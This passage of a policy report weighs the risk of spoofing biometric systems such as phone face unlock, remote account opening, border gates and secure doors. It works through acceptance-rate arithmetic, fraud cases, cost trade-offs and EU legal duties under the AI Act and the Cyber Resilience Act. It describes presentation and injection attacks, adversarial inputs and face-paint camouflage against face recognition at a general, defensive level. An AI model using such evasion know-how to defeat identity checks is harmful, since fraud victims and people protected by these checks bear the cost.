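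As with several stored fingerprints, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries, each succeeding with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random stranger who gets five tries at a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 − 0.9999^5 chance of being accepted, or about 0.05%. An attacker whose fakes the system accepts 7% of the time, the most that FIDO's stricter certificates allow for any one type of fake, has a 1 − 0.93^5 chance in five tries, or about 30%. That is roughly 600 times the stranger's chance.

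The 30% holds only if the tries are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the system always accepts fakes of 7 people in every 100 and never accepts fakes of the other 93. The average acceptance rate is still 7%, but five tries now succeed against only 7% of victims. Twenty tries also succeed against only 7%, compared with 77% if the tries were independent. These are the two extremes for a given average, and real systems fall somewhere between them. Limiting attempts therefore greatly reduces the risk if tries are independent, but barely helps if the same people are always vulnerable.

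A single average cannot tell the two cases apart. In a FIDO test, the laboratory makes one fake of each of 15 volunteers for each attack species and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 tries. The product meets the 7% limit if it accepts no more than ten. Those ten acceptances could fall in very different ways:

| Where the 10 acceptances fall | Average rate | Chance within five tries against a random volunteer |
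|---|---|---|
| One each for ten people | 6.7% | 27% |
| Five each for two people | 6.7% | 13% |
| All ten for one person | 6.7% | 7% |

The last column treats the share of each volunteer's tries that were accepted as the true chance for that person, but ten tries give only a rough estimate. All three products would pass. The bottom row is also uncertain because the group of volunteers was small. If one of 15 volunteers is always vulnerable, the share of vulnerable people in the wider population could be as high as 28%, the upper 95% confidence limit.

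To tell these products apart, a test report has to give the number of accepted tries for each volunteer and each fake. FIDO requires reports to include the overall rate, the sample size and the rate for the most successful species, but not a breakdown by person. The laboratory logs every attempt and keeps the log, so the data probably exist, and a buyer can ask the vendor for a breakdown.

Testers should also make a second fake for at least some volunteers. With only one fake per volunteer, they cannot tell whether a fake worked because the volunteer is easy to copy or because that copy came out well. This matters because an attacker whose first copy fails can make another.

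Until a vendor supplies the breakdown, 30% is the sensible figure to plan with. A criminal who makes five tries with each of 1,000 stolen identities does well in either case, getting about 300 accounts if the tries are independent and 70 if they are not.

### Evidence that people try

A successful evasion leaves little trace, because the system records it as an ordinary match. Evasions tend to be discovered when something else goes wrong, so known cases undercount them and probably overrepresent careless attackers.

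Police in Spain recently arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to a company that issues digital certificates, which people use to sign documents with legal force. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used face-changing software and forged documents in live video checks, along with more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices. The software briefly failed and showed his real face. These are accusations, and the article does not give the number of attempts that succeeded.

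Hong Kong police reported a similar case from 2023, in which fraudsters used eight stolen identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and fooled face checks with deepfakes at least 20 times. In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors described another, in which two people animated photographs they had bought, fed the videos to a government face check and issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* mentions a deepfake fraudster who opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank. The article focuses on the founder of a security company, so the figure should be confirmed by a court or police record before anyone relies on it.

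Some frauds that look like biometric evasion succeed without defeating a recognition system. A New Jersey man went to prison for more than six years after using other people's identities to collect about 2.5 million dollars, mostly in Californian unemployment benefits. He had put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences, so his selfies matched the licences. The face comparison was correct, but the document check failed. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) describes the theft of 95 million euros from the bank Fideuram through AI impersonation. Nothing in that account suggests that a recognition system was involved, and a robustness requirement would not have prevented a fraud that deceived people directly.

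Avoidance has also happened at a border. In 2009, Tokyo police arrested a woman who had got back into Japan after being deported and having surgery on her fingertips. Her fingertips were still her own living skin, so a detector for artificial fingers would have found nothing.

These cases show that criminals evade face checks for money, mostly in remote services. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed. Companies that sell identity checks see far more attempts, but they usually publish only growth percentages. For example, CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports a finding by the vendor Entrust that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. That could be a rise from 20 detections to 53 or from 20,000 to 53,000. Without the number of checks, a bank cannot work out whether to expect one deepfake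 in a hundred applications or one in a million.

The percentage may not measure growth in attacks. If a vendor faces 1,000 deepfakes in each of two years, and better software raises the number it catches from 300 to 795, detections rise 165% while attacks stay level. Detections could also rise because the vendor signed up more customers, or customers in riskier businesses.

Useful fraud statistics would give the number of checks, the confirmed fakes among them and the frauds discovered later, with the same definitions each year. Definitions currently vary between companies. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) describes an attempt by the identity company Persona and the University at Buffalo to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. An operator's own records are often a better guide, particularly if staff recheck a random sample of accepted applications.

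### Four worked cases

The yearly number of successful attacks is the number of attempts, times the chance of passing the biometric check, times the chance of passing the other barriers. The table below uses assumed figures for the attempts and the other barriers to show the method. The biometric figures assume a product that only just meets a 7% limit. Where the table gives a range, the lower end assumes that the same victims are always vulnerable, and the upper end assumes five independent tries.

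| Deployment | Attempts a year (assumed) | Passes the biometric check | Passes the other barriers (assumed) | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screens of 1 million phones | 10 | 7% to 30% | 100% | 0.7 to 3 |
| Remote account opening, 1 million applications | 10,000 | 7% to 30% | 20% | 140 to 600 |
| Border gates, 10 million crossings | 100 | 7%, one try | 50% | 3.5 |
| One control-room door | 0.02 | 7% to 30% | 10% | 0.00014 to 0.0006 |

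The phone figure assumes that thieves steal 1 phone in 100 each year and that 1 thief in 1,000 goes to the trouble of making a fake. Attackers also usually have only about 72 hours to attack a phone or tablet, according to the German office's comments on the CEN draft. On these assumptions, the average owner has at most about 3 chances in a million a year of losing data this way, and a binding requirement would be hard to justify on that number alone. But if a woman's violent former partner has her phone and wants her new address, he is almost certain to try, so her risk is the full 7% to 30%, up to 100,000 times the average owner's.

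In account opening, the risk depends mostly on the number of attempts. The table's figures are based on 1 application in 100 using a fake face, and on document and address checks stopping four fifths of the fakes that pass the face check. Halving the share of fake faces the system accepts would prevent up to about 300 fraudulent accounts a year. Stricter settings also turn away honest customers, and if the system wrongly refuses 2% of them, nearly 20,000 people need another way to apply.

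The biggest uncertainty is whether the 7% applies. FIDO's figure covers fakes shown to the camera. For injection attacks, its laboratories check only that the vendor has documented its protections. On the same assumptions, an injection method that always worked would produce 2,000 fraudulent accounts, and no one could tell from the certificate that the system was vulnerable to it.

The border gate sends refused travellers to an officer, so an impostor gets one try. On the assumed figures, officers watching by camera catch half of the impostors who get through. If the authority removed the officers and let people retry, the same software could admit 30 impostors a year instead of 3 or 4. An impostor may not need a fake. He can borrow a lookalike's genuine passport and present his own live face, which presentation attack detection will pass. The false match rate for random strangers understates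 his chance of being accepted, so the authority needs a test with lookalikes. Most impostors probably want to work or join family, and the safety case depends on the rare one who intends violence.

The control-room door has the lowest estimated frequency of intrusion, but an intrusion there could possibly do the most harm. The table uses a rate of one attempt every 50 years, which is a pure guess because a single door has no useful history. At that rate, an attacker would get through once in 1,600 to 7,000 years, and an expert or insider whose fake always worked would get through once in 500 years. Even that may be too often if one intrusion could kill hundreds of people. The decision depends much more on the possible harm and the effort required than on the estimated frequency.

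Wrongly refusing someone at this door could be more dangerous than an attack. Suppose an engineer needs to get in urgently once a year, and the reader repeatedly refuses her on 0.5% of those occasions. She would be locked out once every 200 years on average, more often than any of the attacks would occur. An emergency override would remove most of this danger, but an attacker may find it easier to beat than the fingerprint reader.

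## Deciding whether a robustness requirement is justified

Estimates of risk do not settle whether an operator should write resistance to attack into a contract or a rule. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Someone gains when the system gives the wrong answer.
2. Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure how often that person would succeed.
3. The harm is serious, or nobody can undo it.
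4. A requirement would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

A deployment needs a robustness requirement if all four conditions hold. If one fails, the right response depends on which. Fooling the biometric reader on a gym locker would do too little harm to justify a requirement, so the gym can leave the reader as it is. If the harm is serious but no product can meet a worthwhile requirement, the operator should limit what a match unlocks or use something other than biometrics.

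### Testing the premises

People profit from fooling some recognition systems. MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, cites a loss of over 77 million dollars from an attack on a tax authority's face recognition, evidently the Shanghai invoice fraud. The evidence about phones is less direct. The Metropolitan Police's *Met urges Londoners to protect their phones from financial fraudsters* describes a gang who chatted to a man outside a Soho bar in 2023, waited for him to unlock his phone and took it. Within minutes they had changed his passcode and moved £5,000 out of his cryptocurrency wallet. They also emptied bank accounts and took out £22,000 in loans. The gang stole £225,000 in up to 60 other thefts and robberies, an average of at least about £3,700. An unlocked phone is clearly worth a lot to a thief, but this gang did not need to fool a sensor to get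 into one.

Accuracy tests almost never show how well a system resists deliberate deception. Google asks makers of Android phones for a false match rate of no more than 1 in 50,000, even when the phone's face unlock is weak in other respects. That rate measures how often the phone accepts a stranger's face, so buyers can't use it to judge whether a photograph would unlock the phone. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the British consumer organisation Which? fooled 133 of 208 phones with a printed photo.

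Harm is the factor that varies most between deployments. A bank can refund stolen money, although the victim may spend months clearing fraudulent loans from a credit record. The harm cannot be undone if someone's violent former partner learns their address, or if people die because an intruder reached a control room.

Whether a requirement would lower the risk at an acceptable cost depends on what products can already do. Some phones already have fairly robust face recognition. According to Speight, Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 reach Google's strictest security class with an ordinary flat camera, and Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones passed the photo test that the S25 range failed. But phone makers have not improved steadily on their own, since Which? fooled a larger share of phones in 2025 than in 2023. Voice detectors with error rates above 10% on unfamiliar fakes cannot meet a demanding requirement,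 so a bank that imposed one would find no suitable product to buy.

### Attackers choose easier routes

Attackers may not need to deceive a recognition system if they have an easier way in. A thief who has watched someone type a PIN does not need a mask, a robber can hold the phone up to its owner's face, and an insider already has a pass. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines the threats that researchers had used to justify their work on crafted inputs, and considers whether a motivated attacker would choose each method. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could spend days optimising stickers, but could also knock the sign over. At a guarded checkpoint, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to glasses printed with a crafted pattern, which would fool the software but not the guard.

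Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks in practice. A gradient shows how to change an input so that a model's error grows fastest. The team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by crafted inputs. They also studied phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain, about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In the small sample of the rest that the team examined, attackers had used tricks known for decades.

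Later work partly supports them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, still relies on there being no concrete case. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks made without inside knowledge of a model work less well on real cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggest.

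This is good evidence that crafted inputs are rare, but it does not prove that nobody uses them. A successful one would probably go unnoticed, as with other evasions, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attacker may not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same procedure, making random changes and keeping whichever works best.

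The objection is also narrow, because Gilmer and colleagues criticise research on tiny, hidden changes to an image. They consider two biometric threats realistic. In one, a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. In the other, a group of banned people tries to get any one member past cameras and guards. In both, the attacker can present almost anything. Their argument therefore does not count against requiring a phone to resist photographs and masks.

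Phone makers have meanwhile been closing easier routes, such as using a stolen passcode. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a setting for use away from home and work. A thief who knows the passcode still cannot open saved passwords, because only the owner's face or fingerprint will unlock them. Changing the passcode requires passing the biometric check, waiting an hour and passing it again. A robber can force the owner to look at the phone once, but would have to hold the owner for an hour to take over the account.

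Android has a similar feature, Identity Check. Google has extended it to every app that uses Android's standard biometric prompt, including banking apps, according to Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues' *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (2026). Each of these changes makes a stolen PIN less useful and a convincing fake biometric more useful. Google seems to have recognised this, because it restricts Identity Check to phones with biometrics in the strictest class (Android, *Protect your personal data against theft*).

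The objection does limit how much resistance is worth buying. Suppose a criminal can fool a warehouse's face reader for £500 or bribe a guard for £5,000. Raising the cost of a working fake to £4,000 makes the break-in eight times as expensive, but raising it to £50,000 makes it only ten times as expensive, because the criminal will bribe the guard instead. The warehouse should strengthen the reader until some other route is cheaper, and then spend its money on securing that route.

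The same limit applies to insiders. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examined a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumed knowledge that only IT staff would plausibly have, and they could bypass the software altogether.

Eykholt and colleagues also suggest monitoring queries, which is cheaper than hardening the model. An attacker usually has to probe the system many times to build a crafted input. In their test on a small image classifier, an attack without inside knowledge needed 63 queries on average, all nearly alike, and simple monitoring usually caught it. In the Shanghai fraud, the app apparently allowed unlimited tries. A requirement should therefore cover cheap fakes and injected video first. It should cover crafted inputs mainly where nobody watches the sensor and the attacker can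 practise on the system or a copy of its model.

### "It is only a convenience feature"

When Which? presented its results to phone makers, several replied that they had never meant face unlock to be secure. Honor called it a tool for convenience. Motorola said it had built the feature for convenient unlocking, recommended a PIN, password or pattern instead, and pointed out that the phone demands one after a restart or more than four idle hours. Fairphone noted that Android keeps its face unlock out of financial apps. All of this appears to be true, and Google's compatibility rules, published by the Android Open Source Project, support it:

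| Android class | Share of fakes accepted, all types together | What a match may open | PIN or password needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 7% | The phone, apps, and the cryptographic keys that protect them | At least every 72 hours |
| 2 | 7% to 20% | The phone and app prompts, but not those keys | At least every 24 hours, and after four idle hours or three failed tries |
| 1 | 20% to 30% | The phone, but no apps that ask for a biometric | As for Class 2 |

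The table rightly limits what a match can unlock when there is weaker evidence that the system resists deliberate evasion. A phone maker that follows this principle can answer demands for stronger face unlock by pointing to the limits on what a face match unlocks.

A thief who reaches the home screen can read messages, look through photographs (some of them of identity documents), send email and receive the codes that other services send by text. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) tested four common email services, including Gmail and Outlook, and found that a text-message code alone was enough to get into all of them. Access to email then gives access to most other accounts, because services send their reset links there. Some providers have probably tightened their rules since 2021, but a bar on payments still does not cover this route.

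The bar also doesn't help someone whose main fear is not theft. A woman hiding from a former partner has her new address in her messages, and he has photographs of her. Class 1 allows a phone to accept up to 30% of fakes. If hers is at that limit, his chance of getting in during the three tries before it asks for a PIN is between 30%, if fakes always work for some owners and never for others, and 66%, if the tries are independent.

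The convenience defence also depends on owners knowing how weak the feature is. OnePlus says that, before turning on face recognition, every user must read a notice saying that an object could trick the camera in rare cases. But a laboratory did this easily with a printed photo. Which? did not consider the notice adequate. It expects a prominent warning during setup that a flat photo, or someone who looks like the owner, could open the phone.

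The makers are therefore right that unlocking a home screen need not meet the standard for payments. They should still give buyers a blunt warning and a second lock for email, messages and photographs. Resistance to a flat photo is also a reasonable minimum, since phones with ordinary cameras can now provide it.

### Stricter systems refuse more of the right people

Resistance can cost accuracy. Eykholt and colleagues trained a small image classifier on crafted inputs, the standard way to harden a model. Its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 2.25% to 51.59%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.07% to 82.60%. Counting every error equally, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes only if more than about 17.5% of the images come from attackers:

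10.47 / (10.47 + 49.34) = 0.175

Comparing the percentage points of accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images with those it gains under attack shows what share of inputs must be attacks for the defence to break even. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison, in which the break-even share for one defence was 7.1%. Few biometric systems face attacks that often. Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate helps attackers who change nothing and hope for a mistake.

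These were classifiers of everyday objects, and errors at a door are far from equal. A fairer comparison weights each error by its harm. Extra strictness is worthwhile if

attacks × fall in the chance of success × harm of an intrusion

is greater than

honest attempts × rise in refusals × harm of a refusal.

The control-room door is assumed to face 0.02 attacks a year, and other barriers stop nine attackers in ten. Suppose a stricter reader accepts 1% of fakes instead of 7%, but doubles an engineer's chance of being locked out in an emergency from 0.5% to 1%. With one emergency a year, the stricter reader prevents 0.00012 intrusions a year and adds 0.005 lockouts. It is better only if an intrusion is more than about 40 times as harmful as a lockout. At a chemical plant without an emergency override, an intrusion may or may not be that much worse.

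For remote account opening, the same calculation with the figures used earlier shows that a setting that halves the share of accepted fakes but refuses another 2% of honest customers turns away roughly 70 to 280 of them for each fraudulent account it stops. That may be acceptable if refused customers can go to a branch, but much less so if the account is their only way to receive a benefit.

Stricter limits on fakes do not always lead to more refusals of genuine users. Google caps refusals at 10% for all three Android classes, although Class 3 allows far fewer fakes, and phones in that class meet both limits. The 10% cap is generous, but these phones show that a better sensor or detector can add resistance without simply raising the threshold.

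Lockouts become dangerous when the biometric is the only way in. In *Stolen Device Protection is blocking all resets*, a thread on Apple's support forum, a reply to salomé113 (2026) describes an iPhone whose face recognition apparently stopped working after an update. The owner could not reset the feature or turn off the protection, because both steps required a working face check. One forum thread shows only that this can happen. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) found a related weakness in account security. Most participants had a spare way into their Apple and Google accounts, but 17 Apple accounts and 10 Google accounts could become inaccessible if the owner lost one item, which in all but one case was their main phone. A robustness requirement should therefore include a limit on how often legitimate users are refused and a fallback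 that works when the sensor fails.

### Some people have good reasons to avoid recognition

A requirement against impersonation protects the person whose face or fingerprint the system has on file, and that person normally wants the protection. When someone tries to avoid recognition, the operator's interests conflict with those of the person in front of the camera, who may be a wanted robber or a protester who does not want the police to record her attendance.

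Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, treat avoidance as a form of self-defence against mass surveillance. They designed face paint patterns for people who cannot control who photographs them. One pattern, optimised against an older face model, cut that model's accuracy to under 1% in simulation. Three other models still recognised 36% to 58% of the painted faces, and 71% to 83% when the team restricted the choice of colours. In trials with 20 people and 1,120 photographs, the patterns worked less well than in simulation. People whose safety depends on not being recognised should therefore not rely on face paint.

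Police have reasons to want face recognition that is hard to evade. London recorded 71,867 phone thefts and robberies in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*, and officers have used live face recognition to look for the thieves. The Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown* credits the cameras alongside specialist teams, drones and electric bikes, so we can't tell from the figures how many arrests came from face recognition. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of banned people trying to enter a guarded site, who also want to avoid being recognised. That site could be a refuge for victims of domestic violence.

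To resist avoidance, a system must be trained to recognise people despite make-up, partial covering and deliberate disguise. That ability works equally well on people who have done nothing wrong, and the vendor can sell it to other customers. A requirement against impersonation has this side effect to a much smaller degree, because detecting fakes at a door does not help anyone track people in a crowd.

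Making a system harder to evade can also harm bystanders more directly. The easiest way to catch more disguised faces is to lower the matching threshold, but this also produces more false alerts. Suppose a camera compares each passer-by with 100 names at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. About 100 of every 10,000 innocent passers-by will trigger an alert. If the operator lowers the threshold until the false match rate is 1 in 1,000, about 950 will.

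The privacy objection is therefore strong for cameras in public places and weak for searches that applicants knowingly enter. Someone who applies for a passport has agreed to give a photograph, and an official can insist on a clear one. Making evasion harder there mostly stops people from getting a second passport under another name. The operator of a street camera has to justify the search before asking how well it should withstand evasion, because making an unjustified search harder to evade makes it worse. When the search is justified, having an officer compare the faces before stopping anyone protects bystanders better than a more aggressive threshold would.

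### No method guarantees robustness

Defences against crafted inputs have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got round seven. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences, across three papers, that proved weaker than their inventors had reported. Detectors meant to spot fakes have similar problems. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that a depth camera, which defeats flat photographs, may still accept a good mask. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a cheap optical illusion that got past face matching and three of these detectors at once.

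Tests also have gaps. Android's biometric test covers copies of the owner's face or finger, but not patterns that might match many people. The Android Open Source Project acknowledges that such patterns could in principle work on depth-based face recognition, and promises to revise the test if someone demonstrates this.

A buyer who treats a certificate as a guarantee can end up no safer. In the border gate example, officers catch half of the impostors whom the software accepts, and an expected 3.5 a year get in. If a new requirement halves the share of impostors the software accepts, but the authority is reassured and withdraws the officers, the expected number is still 3.5.

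But this is an argument against misreading a requirement, and a requirement can be written so that it is hard to misread. It can limit how many printed photos, screen videos and masks a system accepts, and specify a test and a date. A laboratory can check whether a system meets that limit, and a later attack can show that it no longer does. Nobody can guarantee that a system is "secure against spoofing". Apruzzese and colleagues make the economic case for imperfect defences. They argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence is useful if it increases the resources an attacker needs. Even a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is worthwhile, because most attackers have limited knowledge.

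Eykholt and colleagues argue that the demand for near-perfection has slowed research on practical defences. An operator who waits for a perfect fake detector will meanwhile keep using a system that accepts photographs in place of real faces.

The objection is decisive only where even one successful attack would be intolerable. No current test can show that a biometric reader will never accept an expert's fake, so a store of dangerous pathogens should not depend on a reader alone, even a certified one.

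### When to require resistance, limit the match or avoid biometrics

Requiring tested resistance is justified when the biometric check is the attacker's easiest way to something valuable and some products can pass a relevant test. Limiting what a match unlocks is better when most users face little risk and a second check can protect the few things worth stealing. Biometrics are the wrong tool when no product can resist the likely attack, or when refusing access could kill someone. The decisions below depend on the evidence and assumptions above, so an operator with better figures may decide differently.

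| Deployment | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phone home screen, ordinary owner | Limit the match: ask for a fingerprint or PIN for payments, email and saved passwords. Require a plain warning and resistance to flat photos | Few thieves make fakes, but an open phone exposes a great deal |
| Phone check that approves payments or replaces the PIN after a theft | Require tested resistance | The biometric is now the main barrier |
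| Phone of someone at risk from a person at home | Avoid biometrics and use a long passcode that the other person does not know | An abuser can get photographs easily, or press a sleeping person's finger to the reader |
| Remote account opening | Require tested resistance to both presented fakes and injected video, with another way to apply | One working method can open many accounts |
| Telephone banking by voice | Avoid voice as the deciding check | Cloning is cheap and detectors do badly on unfamiliar fakes |
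| Border gate | Require tested resistance, include lookalikes in the test, and keep the officers | Impostors may present their own live face |
| Control room or pathogen store | Require resistance to expert attacks, plus an independent second barrier and a supervised override | One intrusion could be catastrophic, and so could a lockout |
| Emergency exit or emergency stop button | Avoid biometrics | A delay could kill, and an attacker gains little |
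| Search for duplicate passport applications | Require tested resistance to avoidance | The applicant knows about the search, and officials control the photograph |
| Watchlist camera in a public place | Justify the search first. Require resistance to avoidance only for a narrow list of dangerous people, and have an officer check every match | Stronger recognition also exposes people with good reasons to avoid it |

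## Checking what the law already requires

Before an operator writes its own requirement, it should check whether the law already imposes one. In the EU, the obvious law to check is the AI Act, which requires companies to protect certain AI systems against attack. As a product-safety law, it places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Its heaviest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk.

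### The duty to resist attack

Article 15 of the Act, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires every high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Under the article's fifth paragraph, the system must be resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The protections must suit the circumstances and the risks and, "where appropriate", include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

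The general duty probably covers cruder attacks too. Someone who holds up a photograph or injects a video is trying to change the system's output, even if no model made the fake.

The article sets no maximum attack acceptance rate or minimum number of test attempts, and it does not specify the strength of the attacker. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but a vendor can do so with a false match rate and a false non-match rate, neither of which covers attacks. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but it does not prescribe a measure, so a buyer who wants the attack acceptance rate has to ask for it specifically.

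### Which biometric uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on biometrics, reprinted in *Annex I* by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, covers remote biometric identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin, and emotion recognition. The entry on remote identification expressly excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be. Recital 54, part of the explanatory text before the articles, names three such purposes: getting access to a service, unlocking a device and entering premises securely. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not change Annex III.

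Identification is "remote" if it compares a person with a reference database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) apply this test to many examples. The guidelines are not binding, but in its briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

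| Use | High-risk as remote identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone | No | Verification |
| Logging in to a bank account, or phoning the bank | No | Verification |
| Border gate that compares a traveller with the passport chip | No | Verification |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes | It adds an identification search |
| Power-plant entrance that searches a list of permitted staff | No | Staff present themselves to the camera |
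| Stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors | No | Visitors step in front of the camera |
| Cameras in the walls or ceiling of a metro station, used for surveillance | Yes | Passers-by take no active part |
| CCTV image of a burglar, searched against a database | Yes | The suspect takes no active part |

A biometric system can fall outside the high-risk class even if it does more than verification. The system at the power-plant entrance searches a whole list, so it performs identification, but the Commission regards it as non-remote because employees knowingly face the camera. People have to take part, for example by standing in a marked zone and facing the sensor; telling them about the camera is not enough.

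Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Checking visitors against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced public event is outside the class if they must face the scanner to get in. Searching a criminal database at a border gate is inside the class, even though the traveller also faces a camera. This may be because the traveller takes an active part only in the passport check. An authority that adds a watchlist to a gate should get legal advice before relying on the event example.

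Article 15's explicit requirement to resist crafted inputs therefore doesn't cover the best-known uses of biometrics, such as phones, bank logins and staff entrances, where the attacker aims to impersonate someone. A phone owner, for example, has no claim under Article 15 to a face unlock that resists a printed photo. The biometric systems it does cover are mainly surveillance cameras and searches of recorded images, where the attacker usually wants to avoid recognition. Police therefore have a legal claim to a camera that resists face paint.

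The Commission explains that remote identification is high-risk because errors can discriminate and because surveillance can discourage people from protesting or speaking freely. Verification affects those rights less, so leaving it out of the high-risk category makes some sense. But the classification reflects what a system may do to the people it watches, not how much a criminal could gain by fooling it, so "not high-risk" is not evidence that a system needs no protection.

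Recital 54, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, also provides that biometric systems intended solely to enable cybersecurity and personal data protection measures should not count as high-risk. A tool that watches typing rhythm only to notice when an intruder has taken over an account would probably qualify, as would a fake detector sold on its own. A system that also searches for wanted people would not, because it has a second purpose.

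### Whether a door reader can be a safety component

A biometric reader on a control-room door may still come under the Act, because Annex III separately covers safety components in the running of critical infrastructure, including electricity, gas and water supply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. A reader that keeps intruders away from a power station's controls arguably fits. The Commission's draft lists secure access to critical electricity infrastructure as outside the biometrics entry, but this does not settle whether the infrastructure entry applies. The operator should ask the provider for its classification in writing.

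The amendment makes the exclusion firmer for phones. A feature used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also stops a product from becoming high-risk merely because its radio needs an outside assessment. Machinery has moved to its own law, so a face check that controls access to a dangerous machine may have to meet equivalent rules there instead. The Commission must ensure those rules apply by 2 August 2028.

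### When the AI Act duties begin

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many systems will have longer to comply, because those already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company that starts selling a watchlist camera in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged model after December without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives vendors a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the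 camera harder to fool. A buyer in 2028 should therefore ask when the model first went on sale and, if the exemption applies, write Article 15's requirements into the contract.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and biometric readers

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, does cover verification. The official descriptions of its product categories, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), place biometric readers among "important" products of Class I. A fingerprint reader sold for doors is therefore in a stricter group than most connected devices. A phone with a fingerprint sensor probably is not, because a product's class depends on its core function, not its ancillary ones, as the law firm CMS explains in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*.

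According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours. In the presentation *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2026), Mouille, who leads work on the standard for these readers, summarises the requirements as 14 on the product and eight on handling vulnerabilities. The product must have no known vulnerabilities, be secure by default, receive security updates and control access to itself. None of the 14 mentions fake fingers or masks. A published method for fooling a reader would probably count as a known vulnerability, but the technical standard will have to make that clear.

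That standard, prEN 40000-10, is still a draft. The German standards body took comments on it until 13 August 2026 (DIN, *prEN 40000-10*, 2026), after which the draft had to go to a formal vote. A maker of Class I products can assess its own product only if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited in the Official Journal. On 30 July 2026 there was no such standard for any product under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide. If none arrives in time, makers of biometric readers will need an outside assessor or a European certificate.

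Mouille's slides describe three security profiles, which show how much resistance the standard may require. The middle profile adds a vulnerability analysis at level 2 of the Common Criteria scale, which corresponds to attackers with basic potential, and the highest adds one at level 3, which corresponds to enhanced-basic potential. Even the highest profile would therefore cover only attacks rated up to 13 points, while an expert's two-month attack is rated 21. If the final standard keeps these levels, a reader for a pathogen store could carry the highest profile without anyone having tested it against the attacker the store's operators most fear.

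A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part. A police force buying a watchlist system should check that the declaration mentions crafted inputs, since a general security assessment might not cover them.

### Payment rules and other countries

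EU payment law covers some of the checks that the AI Act leaves out. A customer who approves an online payment normally has to supply two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires payment providers to ensure that biometric devices and software have a "very low probability of an unauthorised party being authenticated as the payer". The regulation also requires a temporary or permanent block after at most five failed attempts in a row.

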